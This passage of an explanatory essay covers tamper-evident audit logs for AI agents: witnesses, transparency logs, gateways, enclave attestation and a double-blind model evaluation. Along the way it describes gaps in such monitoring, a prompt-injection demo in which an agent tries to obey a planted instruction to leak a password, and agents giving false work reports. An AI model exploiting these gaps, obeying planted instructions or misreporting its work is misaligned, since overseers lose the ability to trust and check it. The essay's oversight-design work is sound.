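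The agent's run ended at about 10:04, though, so hourly lodging would give the brokerage until 11:00 to rewrite the record. Lodging a fingerprint at the end of each run would leave much less time. The witness also can't tell whether an entry was true when the loop wrote it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges this limit for the whole approach.

halo-record keeps hashes and redacted summaries of an agent's requests instead of their full text. This protects the brother's balance, but the brokerage would need its own copy of the email to show what it said. An investigator could then check that copy against the hash. The package is still at an early stage. Its developer told Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, that most adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, since no well-known organisation offers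 one.

### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry, so its value depends on who holds the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's loop signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model cannot read. The model therefore can't pass off an invented call as a real one, and this safeguard would expose some of the false work reports that Smyth and colleagues found. But the brokerage controls the loop, so it could still sign false receipts.

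A public transparency log serves the same purpose as a witness, but publicly. Its operator combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root fingerprint covers every entry. Independent witnesses sign each new root, which makes it hard for the operator to show different histories to different people.

The same structure lets a firm prove that one entry belongs to a log without revealing the rest. hark can do this with 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. The brokerage could show the brother that the entry about his file was in the original log without showing him anything about other clients. hark's developer has recorded the root of a run in Sigstore, an existing public log, and confirmed from a second computer that it was there.

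*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces these logs back to Certificate Transparency, which has worked on the web for years. A website's certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Many companies issue certificates, and a careless or dishonest company could issue one for somebody else's site. Public logs let site owners watch for this. In 2015, Google used them to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

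Certificate logging works largely because browsers such as Chrome reject most new certificates that come without proof of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. Agents' actions face no such check, because a mail server will deliver the brokerage's email whether or not anyone has logged it. Certificates are also public, so their owners can read the log, while a brokerage could publish only fingerprints of its clients' business.

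*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), one of several proposed standards for agents, would have the agent's operator sign each record and an independent custodian run the log. It is an Internet-Draft, and no standards body has yet adopted it.

### Why a perfect chain can still have missing events

These cryptographic methods can show that nobody changed the recorded events, but not that the loop recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines most of these methods, lists completeness as a non-goal.

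Zhao proves that the gap is unavoidable when an auditor has only the audited firm's records. Suppose the brokerage claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails and a person approved both. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and nobody logged it. The log, its signatures and any fingerprint lodged with a witness are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only this evidence must reach the same verdict. Since the claim is false in the second history, the auditor can never safely confirm it.

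An auditor can disprove the claim that an agent sent only approved emails by finding one unapproved email, provided that the list of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is harder because it requires a record that would have revealed any unapproved email, written by someone the audited people do not control.

### Matching the log with other people's records

Outside parties often already have records of what a local agent did. If the agent issues a $60 refund and sends an email, the client's bank has a record of the refund and an outside mail provider has one of the email. An auditor can compare these records with the agent's log. A payment that appears only in the bank's records suggests a missing log entry, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened.

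Comparing the agent's log with a service's own records works best if the agent has its own accounts. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a mail server has four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log has only three. The log's signatures and chain verify, but people also use the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent or a colleague sent the fourth email.

Approvals need a second record too. If only the agent's own program records that the adviser clicked "approve", the brother has no independent way to check it. Zhao would have a separate server issue a permission that names the recipient and contains a fingerprint of the exact attachment. For the refund, the permission could name the client and the $60, so nobody could later claim it also covered the email.

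Matching records by hand takes staff time and depends on the bank's cooperation. Figuera's protocol, Sello, would automate the matching. When an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and puts it in a public log. The receipt contains the time, the outcome, and fingerprints of the request and the reply. In tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

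Receipts are therefore fast enough to use, but banks and mail providers would have to issue them, and Figuera says current adoption is "zero" because these services have no reason to do so. Outsiders couldn't read a receipt's contents, but they could see which service issued it and how often the same agent used that service. A log's operator could also withhold some of an agent's receipts, and the signatures on the others wouldn't reveal the omission.

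Matching also can't reveal actions that never reach another company, such as the brokerage's blocked sale or a file read from the laptop's own disk.

### One gateway for every tool call

A gateway can close much of this gap. It sits between the agent and its tools, checks whether each request is allowed, and records the request before passing it on. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access attempt at the moment of use. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends the idea to applications with many agents, using a shared layer that controls their interactions and produces audit events.

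The agent must not be able to bypass the gateway. A library inside the agent's program records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run its own code could avoid it. hark uses Linux features to block the agent from every network route except the one through its recorder. The recorder also holds the real passwords and adds them to permitted requests, so the agent never has them.

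In hark's demonstration, a web page contains a planted instruction to send a password to an outside site. The agent tries to obey, but the recorder blocks the request and logs the attempt. The agent also had only a placeholder, not the real password. Passing requests through the recorder added a median of 0.18 milliseconds. But hark is a very small project that runs only on Linux and had no stars on GitHub, so it is stronger evidence that the design can work than that firms can rely on it.

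Numbering the events makes deletions easier to spot. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, places recorders at points such as model queries, tool calls and messages between agents, and each recorder numbers its entries. If someone deleted the blocked sale, event 4, an auditor would find event 5 right after event 3. The brokerage could renumber the later events, but the new chain would not match a fingerprint it had already given its accountant.

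A network gateway still can't record a program opening a file that is already on the laptop, or someone running an agent on a different machine. The brokerage could reduce the first problem by keeping client files on a server that the agent can reach only through the gateway. Preventing the second requires control over employees' computers and accounts, since an adviser could paste a client's question into an agent on her own phone.

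The gateway also concentrates risk. It handles every client's data and may hold the passwords to the firm's systems, so a thief who broke into it could do more damage than one who stole a laptop. If it failed, every agent would have to stop or work without a record. But the brokerage could run the gateway in its own office. Its records would then be kept together within the firm but not pooled with the rest of the industry's, and the model company would not need to hold them.

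### When a chip vouches for the software

The brother still has to trust the brokerage to run the gateway honestly. Hardware attestation could give him evidence about which software ran. Some server chips contain secret keys from the factory. When a protected area of the machine, called an enclave, starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the list. Anyone who knows the correct fingerprints can compare them with the signed list. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's operator can't read it.

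An enclave could run a published recording program that has no command for deleting entries, and keep the log's signing key inside. An expert acting for the brother could check the program and the chip's signature. The brokerage could still switch the enclave off or run an agent somewhere else.

The expert would need to know what the program does, because a valid signature on secret code shows only that some particular code ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible way around this, in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the private code and issues a report tied to the code's fingerprint. The expert would then have to trust the model's review.

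In August 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, published the results of a demanding trial of attestation. It wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. If AVERI sent the questions through Google's ordinary service, Google could see them and might train a later model on them. If Google handed over the model, it would risk its trade secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a trial in 2024 used only GPT-2 and public data, so neither side needed protection.

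*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Google and AVERI both put their secrets into an enclave on Google's cloud, with memory encryption from Intel and a protected NVIDIA processor. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and each side could check its signed fingerprints before sending anything. AVERI could not see the model and Google could not see the questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and that nobody published a score.

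The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues is candid about how much trust remained:

- AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code if software could confirm that those parts had no way to send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to allow this check proved too much work, and AVERI accepted the risk.
- Outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys. They had to rely partly on published fingerprints and an outside check of the build process.
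- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.
- Both sides had to trust the makers of the chips.

The assurance that Google could not see the questions therefore depended partly on trusting Google. The questions were still much better protected than they would have been in the ordinary service. The trial showed that two organisations with real secrets will accept an enclave, but it did not show that an outsider can verify everything inside one. According to the report, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the computing overhead, which it puts at under 5% using NVIDIA's earlier measurements.

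The trial tested a model in a data centre and did not involve an agent's log. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran the assistant OpenClaw in an enclave on Amazon's cloud to prove to users that a published safety filter had checked each answer. Verification caught every simulated attack, including changes to the filter's code and to the finished answer. Responses took 34% longer on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $7.50 a month) for an ordinary one.

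A brokerage could easily accept that. But users still had to trust Amazon, and the model ran elsewhere. Jin and colleagues also warn against advertising the result as proof of safety, because the filter makes mistakes and a dishonest developer could learn to trick it. An attested recorder would have a similar limit, since an agent could still cause harm while being accurately recorded.

Renting Amazon's machine would not count as local execution either. A firm that wants local execution and attestation would need its own server with a suitable chip, which suits a bank better than an adviser with a laptop. Trask and colleagues note that the guarantees fail if the chip's secrets leak, and the owner of the server has the most opportunity to tamper with it. The brother would therefore be relying on the chip to resist tampering by the firm he distrusted.

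### Which arrangement suits whom?

The table shows the four arrangements from the start again, now with the protections that are practical for each firm. A complete record of the loop is still easiest to get with a hosted service, but firms can get a nearly complete one with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Completeness | Integrity | Privacy | Independence from the model company | Who could run it |
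|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the model company | Whole loop, but little of what happens inside the firm's systems | Good against the agent and staff; outsiders must trust the model company | Model company stores what the agent read | None | Anyone |
| Customer's cloud account | Whole loop, plus tool activity if the firm logs it | Good with an outside witness | Firm keeps the log, but prompts reach the model's supplier | The record is independent; the model is not | A firm with a few engineers |
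| Laptop with a remote model | Poor alone; good with a compulsory gateway | Poor alone; good with a collector and a witness | Firm can keep the log, but prompts reach the model company | The record is independent; the model is not | An individual, or a firm that manages its laptops |
| Customer's own hardware | Potentially the fullest, including the model's reasoning | Good with an outside witness; attestation can add to it | Only fingerprints need to leave | Full | A bank, or a skilled individual with a small model |

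A freelance bookkeeper could run halo-record on a laptop and email the log's latest fingerprint to each client at the end of the day. This would cost almost nothing, and the clients could later check that the bookkeeper had not rewritten the log since then. They would still have to trust that the log was complete when the email was sent.

A five-person brokerage probably can't maintain a gateway, so a hosted agent is still the sensible choice. The brokerage could download each transcript and send its fingerprint to an accountant, which would expose any later change by the brokerage or the model company. A firm with a few hundred staff and its own IT department could reasonably require a gateway on every laptop. A bank could do all of this and also use attested servers. But it already compares its payment records with those of other banks, and examiners can demand to see its systems, so attestation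 may add less for a bank than for a firm that nobody inspects.

If the adviser's employer were large enough, it could keep her agent on the laptop, put client files and the gateway on an office server, lodge a fingerprint of the log after each run, and compare the log with the bank's and mail provider's records every month. The brother could then see which files the agent had requested through the gateway and verify that a person had approved only the refund and that nobody had changed the log since the run. He would still have to take the firm's word that no other agent had opened his file.
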